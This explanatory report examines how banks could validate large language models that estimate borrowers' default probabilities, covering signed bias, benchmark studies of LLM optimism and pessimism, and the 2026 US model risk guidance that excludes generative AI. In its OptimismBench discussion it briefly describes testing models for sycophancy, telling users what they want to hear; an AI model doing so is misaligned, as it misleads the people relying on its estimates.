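# Validating large language models with biased probabilities under bank model risk management

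## What is model risk, and what is a signed bias?

Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, what a loan is worth, how much to set aside for losses and how much capital to hold. Any of these models can be wrong, and a bank that acts on a wrong number can lose money. Model risk management (MRM) is a bank's set of practices for developing, validating, approving, limiting and monitoring its models. These practices developed around statistical models such as credit scorecards. A large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, is a different kind of model, but it can also estimate the probability that a borrower will default. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviewed 60 papers on LLMs in credit risk from 2020 to 2025. If an LLM's probabilities are too low or too high on average, the model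 is biased, and the bank needs to know whether its existing practices would catch the bias and what they would then require.

### Why banks manage model risk

Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Both parts of this definition come from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. A model may contain errors introduced anywhere from its design to its code. Or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it wasn't built for, such as a new product or market. An LLM that estimates default risk raises both concerns, since it wasn't built for that task.

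The agencies expected banks to manage model risk like other risks, not to eliminate it, and to focus their effort on the most material models. A model's materiality is how much it matters to a bank, judged by its purpose and by the size of what depends on it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of 2026, a bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model, while a model that drives large lending decisions warrants much closer scrutiny.

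The OCC published guidance on validating models as early as 2000. In April 2011 it joined the Federal Reserve in issuing broader guidance that covered a model's whole life. Bankers call this document SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve told its examiners in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not cover generative AI. SR 11-7 is still the fuller description of the work, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

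### Who builds, validates and audits a model

Under the 2011 scheme, the business unit that uses a model normally owns it and is responsible for its performance. Developers build the model. Validators examine it and can have its use restricted, and they should have had no part in building or using it and no stake in the outcome. Internal auditors check that validation took place on time, that the validators were competent and independent, and that owners kept to the limits on its use, but they do not repeat the validation.

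Validators provide effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have a model changed. All three are necessary, so an expert analyst whose objections nobody has to answer does not provide effective challenge, and neither does a senior analyst whose bonus depends on the model's approval.

Users can also challenge a model, but the Federal Reserve and OCC noted that they are less likely to dispute results that favour them. A lending unit benefits, at least for a while, from a model that understates default, because more applications pass and the loans look more profitable. A model that overstates default will annoy the same people within weeks. Complaints are therefore less likely to reveal understated default, which is the error that loses the bank money on its loans.

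### The three parts of validation

Validation is a critical assessment of whether a model performs as expected and of what it may be used for. It has three parts.

A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. To assess this, a validator reads the developers' documentation, checks whether the data represent the bank's own customers, compares the method with alternatives, and changes the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes by a sensible amount. The validator can do much of this before the model makes any live predictions.

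Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that was not used to develop the model and that matches the forecast horizon, so a 12-month default forecast takes 12 months to test. The choice of test matters because a model can put cases in the right order and still make forecasts that are too high or too low. As the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out, some tests are good at checking the order and others at checking the level.

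Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff have to check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. They also compare its output with that of other models and record overrides, cases where someone set the model's answer aside. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. The agencies particularly emphasized continued validation in good times, when estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic and recent data show little sign of stress.

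### How an LLM yields a probability

A scorecard is a formula that outputs a probability, but an LLM outputs text, so somebody has to choose how to get a probability from it.

The obvious way to get a probability from an LLM is to ask for one. *ProbabilityBench*, a test by Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), includes invented credit memos that describe a company's cash flow, debts and customers, and the model must report the probability that the company defaults within a year. The researchers wrote the rule that generates the defaults, so they know the exact probability behind each memo, which no one knows for a real loan. Their main score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reported probabilities are from the exact ones but not in which direction. Some prompts ask for words instead. One in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026)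 tells the LLM to act as a loan-risk analyst and choose among seven grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which a bank would still have to turn into numbers.

Another way is to look at token probabilities. Before an LLM writes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every candidate. If the question is whether a borrower will default, an analyst with access to these probabilities can compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) for the first token of the answer. For example, if P(yes) is 0.03 and P(no) is 0.87, the result is 3.3%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula with "True" and "False".

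The analyst can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) does this with a question about a borrower whose debt payments take 40% of income, and records how often gemini-3.1-flash-lite, one of Google's lighter models, outputs low, medium or high risk.

For rare events such as default, these methods can give very different numbers for reasons unrelated to the borrower. If a bank repeats a question that the LLM answers in one word, the share of "yes" answers settles at the token probability of "yes" only when the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared, and a 4% chance of "yes" shrinks to about 0.2%. Ten repetitions cannot produce a share of 4% at any temperature, because the share moves in steps of ten percentage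 points. A formula in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) can instead overstate low probabilities. It uses only the first decimal digit and assigns each digit the midpoint of its range, so it never returns less than 5%. This does little harm when the formula is used as intended, to measure confidence in answers to test questions. But a bank that used it for loans with a 4% default rate would overstate the risk regardless of the LLM's judgement.

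Experiments also find that the methods disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open LLMs fixed and changed only the text before them; the average token score of the same answers went from 0.149 to 0.732. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of five labels, and the two barely correlated (0.126, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in the LLM's stated confidence. All three papers study an LLM's confidence in its own answers, and the first two mostly use small models, whereas a default forecast is about a borrower's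 future. The effects may therefore differ in size, but I would not want a validator to assume that they vanish. Either way, a bank has to validate the LLM together with the prompt and the method of reading off the probability, because a change to any of them can change the bias.

### An invented loan portfolio

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an LLM to read 2,000 borrower files, each for a $500,000 loan, and estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within 12 months. The average PD is 3.0%, or 60 expected defaults. A year later, 80 borrowers (4.0%) have defaulted.

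To get from defaults to money, banks use an identity from the international Basel capital rules, which Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write as

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{PD} \times \text{LGD} \times \text{EAD}.$$

Loss given default (LGD) is the fraction of the exposure that the bank fails to recover, and exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding. Suppose the illustrative bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan and every loan is still outstanding in full. The predicted loss is 3.0% × 40% × $1 billion, or $12 million. The actual loss is $16 million.

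Banks cover expected loss through interest rates and provisions, and hold capital against losses beyond it. If the illustrative bank used the LLM's figures to set its rates, it charged borrowers 1.2% of the balance to cover losses that came to 1.6%.

### Signed bias

Signed bias is the average of predicted probability minus observed frequency for a named event, with its plus or minus sign kept. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives borrower $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. Then over $n$ borrowers

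$$\text{signed bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i) = \bar{p} - \bar{y}.$$

In the illustrative portfolio, the signed bias is 3.0% − 4.0% = −1.0 percentage point, a shortfall equal to a quarter of the defaults that occurred. The bias has to be measured as an average because a single borrower's result is almost uninformative. A borrower with a PD of 3% contributes +3 points by repaying and −97 by defaulting.

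Many common scores discard the sign of a bias. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the size of the gaps between them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) note in *OptimismBench* that a model with an expected calibration error of 5 could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither.

Other statistics also show the direction of the bias, but with the opposite sign. Medical researchers compare average predicted risk with the event rate much as a bank would, and then often report a calibration intercept. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. If the LLM had given all 2,000 illustrative borrowers exactly 3.0%, its signed bias would be −1.0 point and its intercept about +0.30. *First-Trimester Gestational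 Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and interprets it as underestimation, but the model almost certainly overestimated the risk. The same passage gives an event rate of 14.7% and a calibration error of 0.341. The calibration error cannot exceed the sum of the average prediction and the event rate, so if the average prediction had been below the event rate, the error would have been below 0.294.

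Signed bias is easy to confuse with several other faults. Random error is scatter around the right value: the LLM gives 2% to one borrower and 4% to another just like the first. Across 2,000 files most of this cancels, whereas a shortfall of one point on every file adds up to 20 unexpected defaults. (Luck affects the outcomes too. Even with perfect PDs the number of defaults would vary from year to year, so the measured −1.0 is an estimate of the model's bias and not the thing itself.)

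Overconfidence means probabilities that are too extreme, too high for risky borrowers and too low for safe ones. These errors can cancel out in the signed bias. If half the illustrative borrowers have a true PD of 2% and half have 6%, and the LLM gives them 1% and 7%, its signed bias is zero even though every estimate is wrong. Where defaults are rare, though, nearly every borrower is a safe one, so overconfidence tends to make the average PD too low. For example, if an LLM exaggerates the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a tenth, a true PD of 4.0% comes out as 2.9%, which is about the bias in the running example.

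In a bank, "bias" most often means unlawful discrimination, which is worse treatment of applicants because of race, sex or another characteristic that the law protects. An LLM that understates PD by one point for every group has a signed bias but doesn't favour any group. If it instead overstates PD by two points for half the borrowers and understates it by two for the other half, it has no signed bias overall but may well put the bank in breach of the law. Statisticians also use "discrimination" to mean a model's ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. A model can rank well and still have a signed bias. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart disease risk that ranked patients almost equally well. At the same 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model picked out 110 men in every 1,000 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, picked out 206.

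Finally, the sign depends on which event the probability describes. The probability of repayment is $1 - p_i$ and its outcome is $1 - y_i$, so each difference becomes $(1 - p_i) - (1 - y_i) = -(p_i - y_i)$. In the illustrative portfolio, the LLM's average probability of repayment is 97.0% and 96.0% of borrowers repay, so the signed bias is +1.0 point for repayment and −1.0 point for default. If a validation report gives a bias of "plus one point" without naming the event, the reader cannot tell whether the bank is lending too cheaply or turning good borrowers away.

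## Do the probabilities of large language models lean in one direction?

LLM probabilities lean in different directions depending on the model, and a single model's lean can change with the wording or type of question. Much of the published evidence compares an LLM's answers with each other rather than with what later happened, so it can't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average.

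### Sixteen models and sixty pairs of questions

Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench to find out whether LLMs favour good outcomes over bad ones. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a clothing shop considers selling online. The LLM reads the scenario and estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that the online channel becomes profitable. In a separate query it reads the same scenario and estimates the probability that the channel does not. Two such questions, about an event and its opposite, form an inverted pair, and consistent answers to them add up to 100. The benchmark's score, Skew, is the amount by which they miss:

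$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100,$$

where $s^+$ is the answer about the good outcome and $s^-$ the answer about the bad one. The researchers call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They put each question to 16 models from eight developers, five or ten times each. They left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals, but including these would change no model's Skew by more than 1.3 points.

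All 16 models had a Skew clearly different from zero. Fourteen had positive scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored +13.1. Two Anthropic models had negative scores, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), but Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

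The choice of model accounted for 35.3% of the variance in Skew between pairs, the scenario for 24.2% and the subject area for 3.7%. (A second analysis in the appendix gives 38.6%, 20.0% and 1.4%.) Both analyses leave over a third of the variance unexplained, so a model's average Skew is a poor predictor of its Skew on any single question. Across 17 models and six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. The subject areas did not include credit, and the researchers chose scenarios where a reasonable estimate would be between 20% and 80%. Most loan books have default rates far below that range.

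As a control, the researchers added 15 questions that state or imply the answer, such as the chance of admission to a programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, with an average offset of 0.00. The models can therefore report a probability correctly, and the inconsistency appears when they have to judge one. This doesn't show that a bank can remove a bias by putting its default rate in the prompt, because the control questions asked for the stated rate itself, whereas a PD requires the LLM to start from an average and adjust it for the borrower.

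Both authors list affiliations with University College London and Holistic AI, an AI governance company that has a commercial interest in audits of this kind. But they released their questions and the models' responses, so others can check the scores. Interpreting the scores is a more serious problem.

### What Skew measures

The formula adds the two answers, so swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would leave every score the same. Skew therefore shows whether a model gives too much total probability to an event and its opposite, but not which of them gets too much.

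Suppose the true chance of success is $p$, and the model answers $p + a$ for success and $(100 - p) + b$ for failure. Then

$$\text{Skew} = a + b.$$

A bank that asks for the probability of default needs the average of $b$ alone, which can't be calculated from the sum. A model that is optimistic in the ordinary sense overstates success and understates failure, so $a$ is positive, $b$ is negative, and they cancel. For example, a model that gives success a 90% chance and failure 10%, when the two are equally likely, is very optimistic but has a Skew of zero.

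In the illustrative portfolio, 4.0% of borrowers default. Suppose the bank also asks the LLM, in a separate query, for the probability that each borrower repays. The table shows four invented sets of answers.

| Average PD | Average probability of repayment | Skew | Label | Signed bias for default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 97.0% | 0 | none | −1.0 point |
| 3.0% | 99.0% | +2 | optimistic | −1.0 point |
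| 3.0% | 95.0% | −2 | pessimistic | −1.0 point |
| 5.0% | 97.0% | +2 | optimistic | +1.0 point |

An LLM with a Skew of +2 may be understating or overstating the chance of default by a point. The same problem affects an example in the paper's abstract, where an LLM rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The Skew is −15, although many readers would call these estimates optimistic.

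Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by splitting Skew into two components, the average success answer minus 50 and the average failure answer minus 50. They define classical optimism as a positive first component and a negative second one, and pessimism as the reverse. They report the split for six models. The last column below is a further calculation from their figures that averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer, which forces the two to agree.

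| Model | Success answer | Failure answer | Skew | Success after forcing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

None of the six models shows classical optimism. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash 3 gave more than 50 to both outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 gave less than 50 to success and more than 50 to failure. The paper defines this pattern as pessimism, but its main table labels both models optimistic. When the answers have to be consistent with each other, Haiku, labelled optimistic, and Sonnet, labelled pessimistic, are almost identical, at 46.7 and 47.3.

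The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers and not from optimism, and that Skew measures coherence, but its abstract still counts fourteen optimistic models. The split is also flawed because 50 isn't necessarily the right answer. If the true chance of success across the 60 scenarios averaged 55, a perfect model would have components of +5 and −5 and would look like a classical optimist. Nobody can check the true average, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

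A simpler explanation for a positive Skew is acquiescence, the habit (familiar from surveys of people) of agreeing with whatever a question proposes, which would push both answers up. The researchers tested for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, by changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or a friend, and the estimates moved by less than two points. But every version of the question named one event, so the test can't rule out a tendency to agree with the event named. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that LLMs leaned towards answering "no" in English, whether that meant agreement or disagreement, and showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. A lean towards "no" would make Skew negative if it carried over to probabilities, so the cause of the positive scores remains open.

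The self-debiasing test has a related flaw. The researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a change the paper reports as 3.6 points, and they concluded that the warning removed only about a third of its +10.0 Skew. But this compares a change in an average with Skew, which is a sum. If both answers fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. A model that followed the warning exactly, by lowering its estimate of success and raising its estimate of failure by the same amount, would leave Skew unchanged. The test therefore shows little about how hard the lean is to correct.

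Asking for recommendations instead of probabilities had a much larger effect. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. GPT-5.4 went from +10.0 on probabilities to −37.4 on recommendations, and six of the seven models turned negative. A negative score here means the model recommended neither course strongly, which isn't a contradiction in the way that two probabilities adding up to 63 would be. A bank that uses an LLM to recommend approving or declining loans can't rely on a test of the model's probabilities.

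### Post-training as a cause

Developers build a chat model by pre-training a base model on large amounts of text, then post-training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people or other models rate highly. Cho and Koshiyama compared the base and chat versions of eleven models. The two versions of each model share the same architecture and pre-training.

Post-training lowered Skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points. It raised Skew in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 points for the largest model and 40.9 for the smallest. Skew rose by 53.5 points for Google's Gemma-2-2b and fell by 2.8 for Mistral-Small-24B. However, only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were usable, and the figure was about 60% for two of the Llama base models.

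This is good evidence that post-training moves the answers and that its effect differs between families. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that post-training sets the sign of the bias. Five of the eleven models kept the sign they had before post-training. Qwen3-1.7B was already negative and became more so, from −12.4 to −21.4. Two larger Qwen models in the main comparison scored +11.2 and +9.6, even though post-training lowered Skew in every Qwen pair. So a bank can't infer the direction of a model's bias from its family.

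The authors hypothesize that the difference comes from the rewards used in training, since Llama 3's favoured helpfulness and Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness. They measured only Skew, so a change after post-training may come from the success answers, the failure answers or both. Still, shifts of this size mean that a vendor could change an LLM's PDs by revising its post-training without changing the base model.

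### Forecasts compared with real events

Known outcomes can show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low, which inverted pairs can't. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. For 2,755 advances, they asked whether a method would achieve the result by a given date, and the right answer was yes. They also wrote 3,656 altered questions, for example with a higher threshold or an extra condition, and set the right answer to no. Across both sets, the right answer was yes for 43% of the questions.

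The table gives the share of "yes" answers from each of six models. The last column is the signed bias of the yes/no answers, calculated from the paper's figures as the overall share of "yes" minus 43%.

| Model | "Yes" to real advances | "Yes" to altered ones | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% | +49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | +19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | −14 |
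| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | −21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% | −23 |

The table shows large errors in both directions on the same questions. The models' answers barely depended on whether the advance was real. Four of the six models said yes more often to the altered claims than to the real ones, and accuracy was close to chance for all of them. The results mostly reflect each model's tendency to say yes or no.

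The researchers' bias index subtracts accuracy on the altered questions from accuracy on the real ones. This equals the sum of the two "yes" shares minus 1, so it has the same form as Skew. The two studies also agree where they overlap. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 score positive in both, and Anthropic's Sonnet models (4.5 in one, 4.6 in the other) score negative. This agreement would fit the idea that Skew partly measures a readiness to affirm whatever the question names, but three overlaps are far too few to establish it.

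The size of these errors is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers marked an altered claim as false because the source paper didn't support it, but another team may have achieved the result. Also, a yes/no answer doesn't show the probability the model assigned. A model that gave every advance a 40% chance would be nearly right on average, but it would say no every time if it output the more likely answer.

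The same study also asked the models to predict when advances would happen. All six models placed advances later than they happened, by an average of 4.9 months for Llama 3.3 and 35.9 months for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 overestimated progress on the yes-or-no questions, where it answered yes too often, but underestimated it on the date questions, where it was 9.5 months late on average. Part of the lateness comes from the study's design, since the date questions cover only advances that did happen, and an unbiased forecaster who was unsure whether they would happen would also tend to guess late.

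In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 32.5 percentage points on average, and by 46.8 points when the prompt contained more context. Repeated runs agreed fairly well (correlations of about 0.77), so repeating the prompt would not have exposed the error. A bank can't assume that giving an LLM more information about a borrower will make its estimate less biased.

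### Evidence from credit

The clearest credit test of whether the probabilities lean high or low is an old one. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the details of 10,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub and asked whether each borrower would repay or the lender would write off the loan. The actual write-off rate was 12.3%. The model predicted write-offs for 1.7% of loans when told to act as the borrower, and 36.1% when given the same information but told to act as an expert in credit risk.

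These are again yes/no answers. A model with perfect PDs that output the likelier outcome would predict very few write-offs, because few borrowers are more likely to default than to repay. The 1.7% therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 understated risk. The 36.1% does show that the model overstated risk, unless it used a cut-off below 50%, because if over a third of borrowers had a PD above 50%, the average PD would have to be above 18%.

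Yang then added LendingClub's average figures to the prompt, including the overall write-off rate. The prediction fell to 27.6%, still more than twice the actual rate. So stating the base rate left most of the gap in place, unlike in the OptimismBench control. Adding the predictions of a conventional machine-learning model brought the figure down to 20.0%. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised it again to 30.1%, and having it simulate a discussion among four experts raised it to 36.3%.

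The prompts that made the overall level of the predicted probabilities less accurate also improved the ranking of loans by risk. Yang measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is guessing. AUC rose from 58.5% with the machine-learning predictions alone to 62.7% with the four experts. A bank that chose its prompt by AUC would have picked one that predicted three times too many write-offs.

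Later credit studies use newer models but mostly report performance scores, not whether the probabilities are too high or too low. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested three small open models on loan repayment and found AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, against 0.73 for LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) does report a direction in the assessment of merchants' payment risk, where LLM judges gave scores 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment experts did. But this gap is measured against human opinion, and the scores aren't probabilities of default.

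The most recent models appear in the credit memos of Dai and colleagues, where the true PDs are known. They tested 16 models, giving each one 25 example memos with outcomes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true PDs. The prompt asked for the probability of default even when no default was more likely, which removes any doubt about the event. Their score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, has no direction, but it does limit the size of a bias. An inequality in the paper implies that

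$$|\text{signed bias}| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}.$$

Only a divergence below 0.0002 would guarantee a bias of less than one percentage point. The paper quotes scores from 0.199 to 0.411 for two models on another of its tasks, predicting peer-review decisions. A divergence of 0.2 would allow a bias of up to 32 percentage points in either direction. The researchers could compute the signed bias from the same data.

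Half of the 16 were decision models, a new type that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan et al., 2026) tested models of this type on paraphrased questions and concluded that evaluators still have to check whether wording affects their outputs.

Credit researchers already have ways to show whether a model's predictions run too high or too low. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which studies models pre-trained on tables rather than text, plots the observed default rate minus the average predicted PD for each of 14 datasets. A positive value means the model underestimated the default rate. A comparable chart for current LLMs would be more useful to a bank than another ranking by AUC.

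Even that chart would not show which way an LLM's probabilities lean on a particular bank's loans. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, note that the calibration errors of LLMs differ across subjects and types of question, and *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that LLM risk scores were poorly calibrated and that their usefulness varied widely from task to task. A bank therefore has to measure the direction on its own loans, with its intended prompt and with default as the named event. Reading that its LLM had a Skew of +10 would not have enabled the illustrative bank to determine whether to expect more or fewer than 60 defaults.

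## Do United States model risk rules cover an LLM?

Current US guidance on model risk does not cover an LLM that estimates default risk. The three federal banking agencies excluded generative AI when they rewrote the guidance in April 2026, and they don't enforce the guidance even for the models it covers. A bank that uses an LLM's biased probabilities to make lending decisions still has to obey the law and avoid unsafe practices. Since November 2026, examiners at one of the agencies have had a separate framework for reviewing such tools.

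### The guidance of April 2026

The agencies issued a single text, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies it to every institution the FDIC supervises.

Along with SR 11-7, the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit scoring models, and the OCC's 2021 handbook booklet on model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The booklet would have settled how to treat an LLM, because it stated that controls on AI should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classifies it as a model. The new guidance leaves the choice of controls on generative AI to each bank.

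SR 11-7 was never formally binding. But it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so banks could not be sure what would happen if they departed from it. The agencies' revised guidance sets no enforceable standards, and according to the Federal Reserve's text, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies also dropped the call to review every model at least once a year, and the detailed duties of boards and senior managers.

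Under an exception in a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank merely for skipping a back-test that the guidance recommends, but can if the bank's neglect of its models makes its lending unsafe.

How much this exception covers depends on what counts as unsafe. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule that defines the term and sets standards for Matters Requiring Attention, which are examiners' notices directing a bank to fix a problem. *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), from the accounting firm PwC, describes the rule as setting a higher standard both for what counts as unsafe and for issuing these notices. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October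 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk because its models are numerous and complex or its business goes beyond traditional community banking. Under the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC had no size threshold, and the FDIC used $1 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell suggests the $30 billion figure comes from the OCC's line between community banks and larger ones.

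A threshold based on total assets can miss the banks that depend most on a model. In the illustrative portfolio, the LLM understated the loss on $1 billion of loans by $4 million, which is 0.01% of assets for a bank with $40 billion. A bank with $2 billion in assets would have half of them in those loans, and if it earns 1% on its assets, $4 million is a fifth of its annual profit. The guidance would be relevant to the smaller bank only if an examiner considered its reliance on the LLM unusual, and even then the guidance excludes LLMs.

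### What counts as a model

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Sullivan & Cromwell also quote a sentence that extended the definition to methods with partly or wholly qualitative inputs, as long as the output is quantitative. An LLM that reads a loan file and outputs "3%" fits this definition well, since the file is text and the output is a number. Under SR 11-7, a bank would have struggled to justify leaving such a tool out of its list of models.

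The 2026 definition is narrower. A model now has to be "complex" and apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies removed mathematical theories, "techniques" and "assumptions" from the definition and left out the sentence about qualitative inputs. They also expressly excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Sullivan & Cromwell read the change as an attempt to reduce the number of systems that banks have to treat as models.

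An LLM would probably meet this definition if nothing else excluded it, because it is complex and uses statistical methods to compute a probability for every candidate token. But a bank could object that the "3%" in the answer comes from patterns the LLM learned from text, and that no statistical or economic theory connects it to the loan file. The older wording left less room for this objection, because "techniques" and "assumptions" cover almost any way of producing a number. In practice, a footnote to the definition makes the argument unnecessary.

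### Footnote 3

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can take actions, such as looking up records or sending messages, as well as produce text. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

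Most published commentary treats the footnote as a postponement, not an exemption. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that general risk management expectations for banks still apply to generative AI. Regulators have indicated that generative AI is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face its risks. The law firm Davis Polk expects the agencies to set out principles for AI in future guidance.

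The text supports this reading but sets no minimum, so a bank whose practices required no test of an LLM's PDs could comply with the footnote without testing them. The footnote will have a stronger effect at large banks, which built their practices around SR 11-7 over 15 years. For them, following the footnote in effect means continuing to follow SR 11-7, which the agencies have just withdrawn.

The exclusion also depends on the technology, not on how much the bank relies on it. Suppose the illustrative bank used a logistic regression and an LLM, and both understated PD by one point. The guidance would cover the regression but not the LLM. The regression is a standard statistical formula that weights a few facts about the borrower, and a validator can inspect every weight, while the LLM's probabilities may change with the wording of the prompt or a vendor's update.

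### Boundary cases

The agencies do not define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank has to decide how to classify a system that uses an LLM for only part of the work. The table classifies five designs using the most natural reading of the text, though the agencies could classify some of them differently.

| Design | Is the output a quantitative estimate? | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
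| A chat model writes a PD | Yes | No |
| An analyst computes a PD from a chat model's token probabilities | Yes | Probably not |
| A chat model labels each borrower low, medium or high risk | Arguable | No |
| An LLM, rebuilt as a classifier, outputs only the probability of default | Yes | Arguably yes |
| An LLM scores text, and a logistic regression uses the scores to compute a PD | Yes | The regression, but not the LLM |

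The footnote most clearly excludes a chat model that writes a PD, because the model generates the number as text, even though the number is a quantitative estimate and may decide who gets a loan. Taking the PD from token probabilities changes little, since the footnote excludes generative AI "models" and the analyst is using the same model either way. A bank could argue that the LLM has generated nothing at that point, because it computes these probabilities before it outputs a word.

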